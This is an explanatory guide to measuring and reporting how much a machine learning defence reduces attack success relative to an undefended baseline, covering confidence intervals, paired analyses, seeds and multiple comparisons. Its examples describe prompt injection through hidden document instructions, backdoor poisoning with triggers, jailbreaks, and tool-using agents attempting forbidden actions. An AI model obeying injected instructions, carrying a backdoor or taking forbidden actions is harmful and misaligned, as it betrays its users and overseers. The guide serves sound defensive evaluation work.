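# How to report the benefit of a machine learning defence against a no-defence baseline

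## What it means to say that a defence helps

Machine learning models can fail in ways that harm people or that an attacker can exploit. A chatbot may give instructions that its developer trained it to refuse, and a model trained on hospital records may reveal whose records were used. A defence is a change to a model's training, to the model itself, or to its inputs or outputs, intended to reduce a stated risk of this kind. Researchers usually show that a defence works by running the same test on a system with and without it. The system without the defence is the undefended model, and its score is the no-defence baseline. The difference between the two scores is the defence's benefit, or at least the part that the test could detect.

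A score of this kind needs several components. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a software library for testing defences, lists under each risk the attacks that cause it, the defences against it and the metrics that measure how exposed a model is. Its eight risks are evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it), poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data), model theft, four kinds of privacy leak, and discrimination. Discrimination, however, has a defence and several metrics but no attack, since a model can treat groups unequally without anyone attacking it, and two of the privacy risks have no defence in the library. An evaluation also needs a dataset, a baseline, and enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from luck.

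### An invented filter

Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads documents and answers questions about them. Someone can hide an instruction in a document, and the assistant may obey it instead of the user. Researchers call this prompt injection. The company builds a filter that removes anything in a document that looks like a command. A tester prepares 200 documents with one hidden instruction each. The assistant obeys 80 of the instructions without the filter and 20 with it.

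The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that a judge rules achieved within a stated number of attempts. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches the output for certain words, or another model. If a defence lowers the ASR from 40% to 10%, the absolute reduction is the baseline rate minus the defended rate, or 30 percentage points. The relative reduction is those 30 points divided by the baseline rate, or 75%. Both are correct, but 75% sounds better, which is a good reason to report the two rates themselves.

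Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same documents will give a somewhat different count. A seed is the number that fixes a random part of a run, such as a model's initial weights, the order of its training data or the words it samples. Suppose the tester runs the filtered assistant with five seeds and gets 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. The mean is 10%. The standard deviation, about 3.2 points, measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The standard error, about 1.4 points, measures the uncertainty of the mean (for independent runs, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs). Papers print either one after a ± sign, so it's worth checking which, since with five runs the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges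 contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, and here it runs from roughly 6% to 14%. These measures of uncertainty cover only the variation between seeds, because every run used the same 200 documents.

The filter might also reduce utility, which is how well the system still does its ordinary job, including answering harmless requests. A filter that deletes half of every document will stop hidden instructions very effectively, but it will also remove text the system needs. If the filter has a second model rewrite each document, the rewriting alone may garble many hidden instructions. A matched control can test for this. It is a system that gets the same amount and kind of extra processing without the defence's active ingredient, which here means the same rewriting with no order to remove commands. If the control alone brings ASR down to 15%, the order to remove commands accounts for only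 five of the thirty points.

Finally, whoever wrote the 200 hidden instructions had presumably never seen the filter. The test so far gives no reason to expect the 10% figure to hold against an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker designs or tunes with knowledge of the particular defence.

### What to compare a defended score with

A score of 10% means little without a baseline to show whether it is strong or poor. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends baselines for this reason. The guidance covers what models can do and excludes safeguard testing, but the same reasoning applies to defences. A defended model's score has three natural reference points: the undefended model under attack, the undefended model with no attack, and chance.

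The undefended model's score under attack shows how large a problem there was to solve. The same model's score with no attack is the floor, a term that also covers the score when the attacker only guesses. The floor need not be zero. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, reports both scores. Averaged over thirteen datasets, its undefended model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.72 under a standard attack and 0.01 with no attack. The 0.01 arises because some ordinary tasks happen to resemble the injected ones, so the judge, itself a language model, counts a normal answer as a successful attack.

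Running the model with no attack also gives a reference point for utility. Three of the tested defences show why this reference point matters. PISanitizer cleans the text before the model reads it, SecAlign++ trains the model to ignore injected commands, and Attention Tracker is a detector that blocks whatever it flags.

| System | Utility, no attack | ASR, no attack | ASR, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|
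| No defence | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A low attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to show that a defence helps, because a system that refuses everything has a perfect ASR. Attention Tracker has the best ASR of the defences compared, but its utility is zero on five of the thirteen datasets even when there is no attack.

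Sometimes the floor is high enough to change how a result should be read. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that classifies photographs of faces by adding training images with a trigger, so that the model would put any image with that trigger into a class the attacker chose. The poisoned model did this to about 96% of images with the trigger. A clean model, which had never learned the trigger, put about 8% of them in that class by mistake. A perfect defence would therefore lower the rate from 96% to 8%.

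A similar test used a language model that sorts sentences by sentiment, with 67 poisoned examples among 67,349. A defence called ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 8.0%. ONION removed the trigger from every test input in every run, so the remaining 8% can hardly be due to the backdoor and is more likely ordinary error. Someone who took zero as the target would wrongly conclude that about one attack in twelve still succeeds.

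When the attacker answers a yes-or-no question, the reference point is chance. In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. A common metric is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and guessing should score 50%. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, checked this with "blind" attacks that never query the model. On one dataset, the members came from older books and the non-members from books published in or after 2023. A simple classifier using only the words in each passage reached an AUC of 91.4%, against 88.0% for the best published attack with access to the model. Blind attacks beat the published ones on all eight datasets they examined. On data like that, a privacy defence could stop every leak and still leave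 an attack scoring far above 50%, because the members and non-members differ regardless of the model. The score an attack can reach without the model therefore needs to be measured, as it may be far from 50%.

### Three claims from one pair of numbers

Suppose the filter's 40% and 10% figures are correct. The company can make the descriptive claim that, in these runs, hidden instructions succeeded less often with the filter than without it. Only a counting mistake could make that false. It can make the inferential claim that the filter reduces prompt injection, which implies that the difference would recur on new runs and on documents the tester did not pick. Or it can make the evaluative claim that the assistant is now safer, which also requires an argument that this rate is a good proxy for safety.

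Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and explain it with an imaginary medical trial. Doctors randomly assign patients to standard care or a new treatment. After three years, 40% of those on standard care are alive, compared with 65% of those on the new treatment. These figures are enough to show that, among these patients, a larger share survived on the new treatment. To say that the treatment improves survival in general, the doctors must reason from their sample to a wider population, which requires at least a significance test. To call the treatment superior, they must also justify judging it by three-year survival, since side effects, cost and access might matter too.

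The step from description to inference can fail just because results vary with the random seed. When Waheed and colleagues poisoned only six training sentences, the undefended model's ASR averaged 19.2%, but single runs ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%. ONION reduced the average to 7.9%. Someone comparing that average with a single undefended run could have reported a benefit of 26 percentage points or a harm of nearly six, depending on the run.

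A defence's benefit can also disappear when the attack is stronger. The same group tested differentially private training, a privacy method that limits how much any one record can influence a model. With 67 poisoned records, it cut the backdoor's ASR from 98.9% to 2.0% at its stricter setting. With 3,367 records, the ASR stayed at 98.6%. Both results are sound, but reporting only one would mislead readers about how much the defence helps.

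A defence's effect also does not always carry over from one model to another. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) covers two simple defences, one that repeats the user's request and one that puts markers around outside text. With no attack, they raised utility by 10–13% on two language models and lowered it by 3–7% on a third.

The same gap arises with ordinary benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a significant difference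 between a defence and the baseline on 200 documents may not support a claim about documents in general.

Judging whether a defence helps is also difficult because a defence against one risk can worsen another. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of such side effects, gives the example of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs so that such inputs fool it less often. The same training makes membership inference easier, so the resulting model can be safer for the classifier's owner but less safe for the people in its training data.

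### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures the quantity it is meant to measure.

The medical trial's comparison would be incoherent if the doctors compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. More patients or a smaller p-value would not fix that. Attack studies do make this mistake. In one published comparison of jailbreaks (attacks that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse), one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method succeeded on a request if any of 392 sampled responses complied, while the second had only one response per request. If a request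 has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time.

The same arithmetic can produce the invented filter's whole benefit even if the filter has no effect. Suppose every hidden instruction has a 5% chance of succeeding per try, with or without the filter. Ten tries per goal give an ASR of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%, and two tries give 1 − 0.95², about 10%. A tester who allowed ten tries against the bare assistant and two against the filtered one would measure the full 30-point reduction.

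Validity can fail even when the defended and undefended systems are tested identically. One well-known jailbreak study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated the policy it was supposed to violate. A filter that blocked such questions would lower the ASR without making anyone safer.

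A test set can also be correct but narrow. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, finds that most existing test sets concentrate on a single, visible, plainly worded instruction that applies unconditionally and leaves no trace in the system's memory. A reduction measured on these test sets has been shown only for that kind of injection. A judge that errs more often on the defended system's outputs than on the undefended system's will also create or hide a difference by itself.

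### True numbers, overstated claims

The filter's fall from 40% to 10% could be perfectly accurate in each of these cases, and the claim built on it still too large:

- The 40% comes from last year's version of the assistant, and part of the fall belongs to the newer model.
- Nobody ran a matched control, and any rewriting of the documents would have done as well.
- The company tried several seeds and published the one on which the filter looked best.
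- The attacker did not know that there was a filter.
- All 200 hidden instructions follow a template that the filter's developers had used in training it.
- The filter changes the style of the assistant's answers, and the judge mistakes the new style for a refusal.
- Half of the harmless documents now come back empty, and the announcement gives no figure for utility.
- The announcement says only "75% fewer successful attacks", which would be equally true of a fall from 0.4% to 0.1%.
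- The filter sends every document to an outside service, so the risk of a privacy leak rises as the risk of injection falls.

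## Statistical theory: measuring a reduction and its uncertainty

### Three measures of one change

Write p₀ for the undefended model's ASR and p₁ for the defended model's. In these symbols, the absolute and relative reductions, and a third common measure, the odds ratio, are:

- Absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁
- Relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀
- Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The odds of an attack are its chance of succeeding divided by its chance of failing, so an ASR of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and the further it lies below 1, the more the defence has cut the odds.

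| Fall in ASR | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 1 point | 50% | 0.49 |
| 80% to 40% | 40 points | 50% | 0.17 |
| 99% to 90% | 9 points | 9% | 0.09 |

A relative reduction exaggerates the benefit of a defence against an attack that seldom worked anyway. Falls in attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 1% and from 80% to 40% are both relative reductions of 50%, but in 1,000 attempts the first stops 10 attacks and the second stops 400. An absolute reduction makes a defence look better than it is when the attack used to work most of the time. After a 40-point fall from 80% to 40%, an attacker with five independent tries still gets through 92% of the time. The odds ratio exaggerates small gains when the ASR is close to 100%. A fall from 99% to 90% cuts the odds by 91%, but nine in ten attacks still succeed.

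The relative reduction also depends on which outcome one counts. If a company counts blocked attacks instead of successful ones, the fall from 2% to 1% becomes a rise from 98% to 99%, a relative improvement of about 1%. The absolute change is one percentage point either way, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. When p₀ is zero, the relative reduction is undefined.

### Spread between runs, precision of the mean

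The standard deviation measures how much results vary between runs, and the standard error measures how uncertain their average is. Ortin (2026) calls the first stability and the second estimation uncertainty in *SafeLLM4SE*, a method for testing language models that write software. In one of Ortin's invented examples, two models take the same test 100 times each. Their average scores are 0.53 and 0.54, but their standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.34. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages run from about 0.50 to 0.56 and from 0.47 to 0.61. Another 300 runs each would roughly halve the width of the intervals but leave the standard deviations about the same. A company that trains one defended model and deploys it gets a single run, so the standard deviation matters to it at least as much as the average.

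Authors should state which of the two quantities their error bars show and which source of variation the bars capture, according to the conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). Many don't, and *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, an essay on evaluation practice, gives examples of AI companies' charts whose error bars aren't clearly labelled.

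A success rate has a standard error even in a single run, because the number of attempts is finite. If n independent attempts each succeed with the same probability, the standard error of the observed rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). The previous section's invented filter let through 20 hidden instructions in 200 documents, so the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the 95% normal-approximation interval for the filtered assistant is 5.8% to 14.2%.

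The simplest way to calculate the standard error of the reduction is to treat the two success rates as independent and combine their standard errors as √(SE₀² + SE₁²). The filter's reduction from 40% to 10% then has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 38 points.

That discards information, because both assistants read the same 200 documents. Suppose the filter stopped 60 of the 80 successful instructions and let through none that had previously failed. A paired analysis takes the difference for each document (1 where the filter helped, 0 where it changed nothing) and computes the standard error of those 200 differences. The interval narrows to about 24 to 36 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing subtracts twice the covariance between the two systems' scores from the variance, so it narrows the interval whenever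 the two systems tend to fail on the same items. In one of the paper's examples, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third without any extra testing. An adaptive attack uses different prompts for the defended and undefended systems, which rules out pairing by prompt, but a tester can still pair by attack goal.

A relative reduction needs a different calculation because p₀ is also uncertain and is in the denominator. The textbook method uses the logarithm of p₁/p₀, whose standard error for two independent samples is √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n₀p₀)]. For the filter's relative reduction of 75%, this gives an interval of 61% to 84%. The same approach gives an odds ratio of 0.17, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.29. Both calculations fail if either count is zero.

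### Why 2,000 outputs may be worth only 200

If the filter test were run ten times and each document gave the same result every time, the nine repeats would add no information, and the filtered assistant's standard error would still be 2.1 points. Counting all 2,000 outputs as n in the formula would wrongly shrink it to 0.7 points.

Miller separates the two layers of variation. Let x be a prompt's own success probability, which differs between prompts, and let σ² be the variance of single outputs to one prompt. With n prompts and K outputs for each, the variance of the average is

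(Var(x) + mean σ²/K) / n.

Repeats shrink only the second term. If success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the mean σ² is 1/6. Two outputs per prompt then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Averaging the repeats within each prompt, then computing the standard error across those averages, accounts for this. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, makes repeats agree, but Miller advises against it because it changes the system under test and can push the variation into the differences between prompts. In the evenly spread case, with true-or-false answers, it triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4.

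Prompts can also be related to each other. Ten rewordings of one harmful request are more like ten outputs to one prompt than ten separate requests. Miller shows the size of the effect with DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for shared passages gave 1.34. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) includes the number of independent sources in planning how precise an evaluation will be.

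A cluster bootstrap handles both kinds of dependence. The analyst draws whole families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, and keeps every output from each. The analyst then recomputes the reduction, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of showing a model the security tests before it writes a program, which resembles a defence. The study contains 2,705 generation attempts but only 31 tasks, so the researchers resampled tasks rather than attempts. Over nine combinations of model and benchmark, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 19.3 points on average, although it fell in two of the nine. They also ran sign-flip tests, which assume that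 if a method makes no difference, each task's change was equally likely to have gone the other way. After correction for the number of tests, the smallest p-value in the study was 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Treating the 2,705 attempts as independent would probably have made the method look clearly successful.

Pooling repeats as if they were independent does not always change a study's conclusions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether language models that act through software tools attempt forbidden actions, and whether a safety instruction in the system prompt reduces this. They treated the three repeats of each configuration as independent and acknowledged that this makes the standard errors too small. As a check, they redid the analysis 100 times, each time keeping one randomly chosen repeat per configuration. Of 16 significant comparisons, 13 remained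 significant every time, including the safety instruction's benefit over a neutral prompt in all six models. The other three had the smallest effects.

### The dispute over small tests

Miller recommends normal-approximation intervals as the general method. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that the central limit theorem needs more data than many evaluations have. They simulated 80,000 test results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, from models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. The "95%" normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often on smaller tests. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, did not solve the problem.

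The normal interval also gives absurd results when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. One success in 20 attempts gives a range from −5% to 15%. No successes gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never succeed.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. They disagree about the smaller tests that people actually run, such as the 164-question benchmark in Miller's own worked example. One objection to Bowyer and colleagues is that normal intervals suffice when their assumptions hold. They reply that nobody knows in advance how large a test must be for that, and that the alternatives are just as easy to run and no worse on large samples.

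For defences, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a defence that works pushes the ASR towards zero, where the normal interval fails worst. If a defended system's true ASR is 1%, a test of 100 attempts will produce no successes 37% of the time. The normal interval misses the true ASR whenever this happens, so it misses in at least 37% of tests, when it should miss in 5%.

For a single rate, the simplest replacement is the Wilson interval. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible true rate. One success in 20 attempts gives an interval of 0.9% to 23.6%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. If all rates are treated as equally likely beforehand,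 the true rate after s successes in n attempts has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. To compare two independent systems, one draws a few thousand pairs of rates from their two distributions, computes the difference or odds ratio for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method works even with zero successes.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a wider set of methods by simulation and built the results into a software package, evalstats. Its defaults for success-or-failure data from 15 to 100 items are these:

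| Task | evalstats default |
|---|---|
| Interval for one success rate | Wilson |
| Interval for a difference on the same items | Bonett–Price |
| p-value for one difference on the same items | McNemar's mid-p test |
| Intervals for several differences at once | Bonett–Price with Šidák's correction |
| p-values for several differences at once | Shaffer's or Romano and Wolf's procedure |
| Fewer than 15 items | No statistics |

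The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement (defence helped, defence hurt) and then uses the normal formula for paired data. For the invented filter, it gives 23 to 36 points. McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two systems disagree. Arawjo found the Bonett–Price interval more dependable in the worst case than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired data, which deteriorated beyond about 125 items. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about bootstrap intervals, finding them too narrow nearly everywhere below 100 items. A cluster bootstrap with 31 tasks should have the same problem, because its effective sample is also small.

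All these intervals assume that the verdicts are correct. If the judge is a biased language model, more data only makes a false effect look more certain. evalstats addresses this with prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a random subset of outputs to estimate the judge's error and correct the full set. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels per condition and recommends at least 30. If the squared correlation between judge and humans is 0.4, then 50 human labels among 1,000 judged outputs give about the same precision as 81 human labels alone. The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees well with people. In one simulated setting with a strongly biased judge, uncorrected tests raised false alarms about 37% of the time, although Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81.

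### What zero successes can show

If n independent attacks all fail, the upper 95% bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". With a true success rate of p, all n attacks would fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 200 failed attacks, the bound is 1.5%, so the result is still compatible with 15,000 successes in a million attempts. This bound is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3.7/n.

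The n in the rule of three has to count independent trials. Cartagena and Teixeira gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 legitimate requests 648 times, and it never triggered the rules that detect forbidden actions. With n = 648, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the false alarm rate. But the 648 runs came from only 12 scenarios, repeated under different prompts and settings. If each scenario tends to produce the same result every time, the effective n is closer to 12, and the exact bound for n = 12 is 22%. The bound also holds only for attacks like those in the test.

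### The ONION defence, worked in full

Waheed and colleagues measured ONION, the defence that deletes out-of-place words, over five runs at each level of poisoning. The ± values are standard errors.

| Poisoned training sentences | Undefended ASR (%) | ASR with ONION (%) | Absolute reduction | 95% interval | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.27 ± 1.16 | 8.04 ± 0.72 | 90.2 points | 87 to 93 | 92% |
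| 6 (0.01%) | 19.21 ± 5.68 | 7.85 ± 0.81 | 11.4 points | −4 to 27 | 59% |

The intervals use Welch's method, which allows the two groups of runs to have different spreads. With 67 poisoned sentences, the standard error of the difference is √(1.16² + 0.72²), or 1.37 points. Because five runs estimate the spread only roughly, Welch's method uses a multiplier of 2.39 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of 90.2 ± 3.3 points. Any reasonable method would still show a large reduction.

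With six poisoned sentences, the standard error of the difference is √(5.68² + 0.81²), or 5.74 points, and the multiplier is 2.74, so the interval includes zero. Two easy mistakes would have given an interval that excludes zero. Using 1.96 as the multiplier gives 0.1 to 22.6 points. Mistaking the standard errors for standard deviations, and so dividing them by √5 a second time, gives 4 to 18 points.

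The relative reduction of 59% is even less certain, because its denominator is the uncertain baseline. Fieller's method, which gives intervals for a ratio of two uncertain averages, puts the ratio of defended to undefended ASR between about 0.2 and a little more than 2. These calculations assume that variation between runs is roughly bell-shaped, which is doubtful for rates that range from 2.1% to 33.9%, so the intervals are only approximate.

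ONION also removed the trigger from every test input when there were six poisoned sentences, so these results are not evidence that it fails in that case. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the attack, which sometimes planted a working backdoor and sometimes didn't. It would be fair to report that ONION's benefit at this level of poisoning is uncertain because the attack is unreliable, but not that ONION cuts attacks by 59%.

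The standard errors also leave out the variation that comes from the choice of test sentences. All runs used the same 872 sentences, and the ASR counts only those outside the attacker's target class, presumably about half. At an ASR of 8%, sampling about 430 sentences gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the 0.72 points from variation between runs.

Some of the remaining 8% may be ordinary misclassification. With 67 poisoned sentences, the model defended by ONION classified 94.2% of clean sentences correctly, an error rate of 5.8%. If that rate were the same for both classes, ordinary errors would account for 5.8 of the 8.0 percentage points. But error rates can differ between classes. When Waheed and colleagues used differentially private training against the same attack, the model trained with the stricter setting misclassified 9.9% of clean sentences but put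 only 2.0% of triggered sentences into the target class.

The floor may also be lower than 5.8%. The lowest undefended run with six poisoned sentences had an ASR of 2.1%, which suggests that a model with no working backdoor can score about that low. With ONION the average was 7.9%, possibly because deleting words itself pushes some sentences into the target class. ONION would then add apparent attack successes whenever the backdoor has failed to take hold. Running the clean model with ONION on the triggered sentences would settle this, but the published table gives only the clean model's accuracy. Against 67 poisoned sentences, ONION removed 98% of the removable ASR if the floor is 5.8%, or 94% if it is 2.1%.

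### Five points or one standard error

Elsewhere in the same work, Waheed and colleagues study the side effects of defences and repeat each experiment ten times. They treat changes "smaller than 5 p.p. or within one standard error" as not significant, so a change counts only if it is at least 5 percentage points and more than one standard error.

A difference of one standard error is weak evidence that a defence works. A range of one standard error either side of an average contains the true average about 66% of the time for ten runs and 63% for five. If a defence has no effect at all, the difference between two ten-run averages will exceed its own standard error in about a third of experiments, and will exceed the standard error of just one of the averages in nearly half. The standard error between runs also leaves out variation due to the choice of test items, dataset, model and attack.

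Applied to the ONION table, the rule errs in both directions. The 11.4-point reduction with six poisoned sentences passes because it is larger than five points and about twice its standard error, but its 95% interval includes zero. In the same runs, ONION lowered clean accuracy from 95.39% to 93.51%. Under the rule, this 1.9-point loss would count as insignificant, but its Welch interval runs from 1.1 to 2.6 points, so the loss is almost certainly real. Whether two points of accuracy matter is a separate question, which can be decided with a five-point threshold if someone chose the threshold for that purpose beforehand.

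The same threshold can support a claim of no important effect if the whole interval lies within it. Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training changes how well an attacker can infer a person's race from a model's outputs. On census data, at one strength of training, the attacker's accuracy rose by 1.7 points, with an interval of −0.3 to 3.7, so an effect of five points is implausible. On a set of face photographs, the rise at the same strength was 5.6 points, with an interval of −5 to 16. That interval is compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or a serious harm. Waheed and colleagues declined to draw a firm conclusion from their mixed results.

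### Many comparisons

The 5.6-point rise was the largest among four strengths of adversarial training. The experiment also covered two datasets and two personal attributes, which makes 16 comparisons in total. Among that many, one will often look impressive by luck. If no effect exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Cartagena and Teixeira planned 18, so they required a p-value below 0.05/18, about 0.0028. All 18 comparisons passed at 5%, and 16 passed after correction. Holm's method, which Liang and colleagues used, is less strict but gives the same protection. It checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next smallest against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Šidák's correction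 widens each confidence interval so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain their true values.

A large reduction remains clear after correction for multiple comparisons. Waheed and colleagues tested ONION at five levels of poisoning, and the Bonferroni interval for the 90-point reduction still runs from about 85 to 95 points.

Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets in a real test, repeatedly drawing 20 tickets from a pool of 120. A developer who took the prompt with the best score would have chosen an inferior one in 43% of draws. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and in about 90% of draws at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference, even after Šidák's correction. With the evalstats defaults, this happened in only 0.6% of draws, but 20 tickets were enough to rule out the worst prompt in just 3% of draws, while 80 tickets were enough in 97%.

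The same applies to someone comparing eight versions of a defence. The correction for multiple comparisons should count every version, setting and metric that could have produced the headline result, including those left out of the paper.

### Choosing the number of runs and prompts

The sample size depends on the smallest reduction worth detecting. For two independent groups of n runs with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the number needed to detect a true reduction of δ in 80% of experiments, at the 5% level, is roughly

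n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₀² + σ₁²) / δ².

In the ONION experiment with six poisoned sentences, multiplying the standard errors by √5 gives standard deviations of 12.7 and 1.8 points. Detecting a reduction of 11.4 points would take about ten runs in each condition, or twelve after correcting for the small sample, and detecting a reduction of five points would take more than fifty. These are rough guesses, because with only five runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be nearly three times the estimate, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation.

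Most of the extra runs here should go to the undefended model, because its results vary more. Doubling the runs with ONION from five to ten would lower the standard error of the difference from 5.74 to 5.71 points, while doubling the undefended runs instead would lower it to 4.10. When the baseline is noisier, researchers who tune and rerun the defence many times but run the baseline only once are putting their effort into the wrong model.

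Five runs are also too few for a two-sided sign-flip test to reach a p-value of 0.05. If each defended run shares a seed with an undefended one, the five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however large the benefit. The test needs at least six pairs to reach 0.05.

Miller gives a version of the sample-size formula for prompts that includes both the variation between questions and the variation between outputs to the same question. In one example with plausible values, detecting a difference of three percentage points requires 969 independent questions. In another, with 198 questions, increasing the number of outputs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to 7.5.

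A test too small to detect a benefit can't show that there is none. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested whether blocking forbidden actions as a model attempts them leads it to attempt fewer. The attempt rate differed by at most 4.5 points in any model, but their samples could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. They therefore reported no *detectable* deterrent effect and said that a smaller one might exist. The same defence significantly reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 points.

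Ortin proposes repeating runs until the confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width or the budget runs out. The width has to suit the expected ASR. With Wilson intervals and a target width of ten percentage points, a test with an observed ASR of 50% stops after 381 attempts, but one with no successes stops after 35, when the true ASR could still be almost 10%. Stopping as soon as the *benefit* looks significant, rather than when the interval is narrow enough, raises the risk of a false positive. Each look at the results is another comparison, so a tester who looks often enough will eventually find a benefit in a defence that has none.

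## Experiments that change only the random seed

The meaning of a standard deviation over repeated runs depends on what changed between the runs. Five seeds may change only the words sampled from one trained model, or each seed may produce a newly trained model. A paper can truthfully report a "mean over five seeds" in either case, but only retraining shows whether someone who repeated the work would get a similar result.

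In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one learning algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation separately and found that the choice of data usually mattered more than the initial weights.

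### What a seed can change

| Random part | What a new seed changes | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Initial weights and the order of the training text | The defence works on other models built the same way |
| Post-training | Order of the examples that teach the model to follow instructions and refuse | The defence still works after the developer repeats the safety training |
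| Defence training | Initial weights and data order of the defence itself | Someone who retrains the defence gets a similar benefit |
| Attack | Planted examples, or the starting point of the attacker's search or training | The defence holds when the attacker tries again |
| Sampled outputs | The words of each answer | The same system behaves this way on another occasion |
| Data split | Which examples go to training, tuning and testing | The benefit isn't peculiar to these examples |

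Fixing every seed still leaves some variation. Graphics processors don't always do their arithmetic in the same order, so rounding errors differ slightly between runs, and a language model used as a judge can give the same answer different scores.

A defence can also have several trained parts. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two: first a codebook of 800 recurring patterns in a language model's internal activity, then a detector that uses those patterns to estimate whether an answer is turning harmful. They repeated the detector's training with three seeds, but every repeat reused the codebook and settings from the first seed. The spread between repeats therefore measures how much the score varies when the detector is retrained on that codebook. It doesn't measure how much the score would change with a second codebook, which would contain different patterns.

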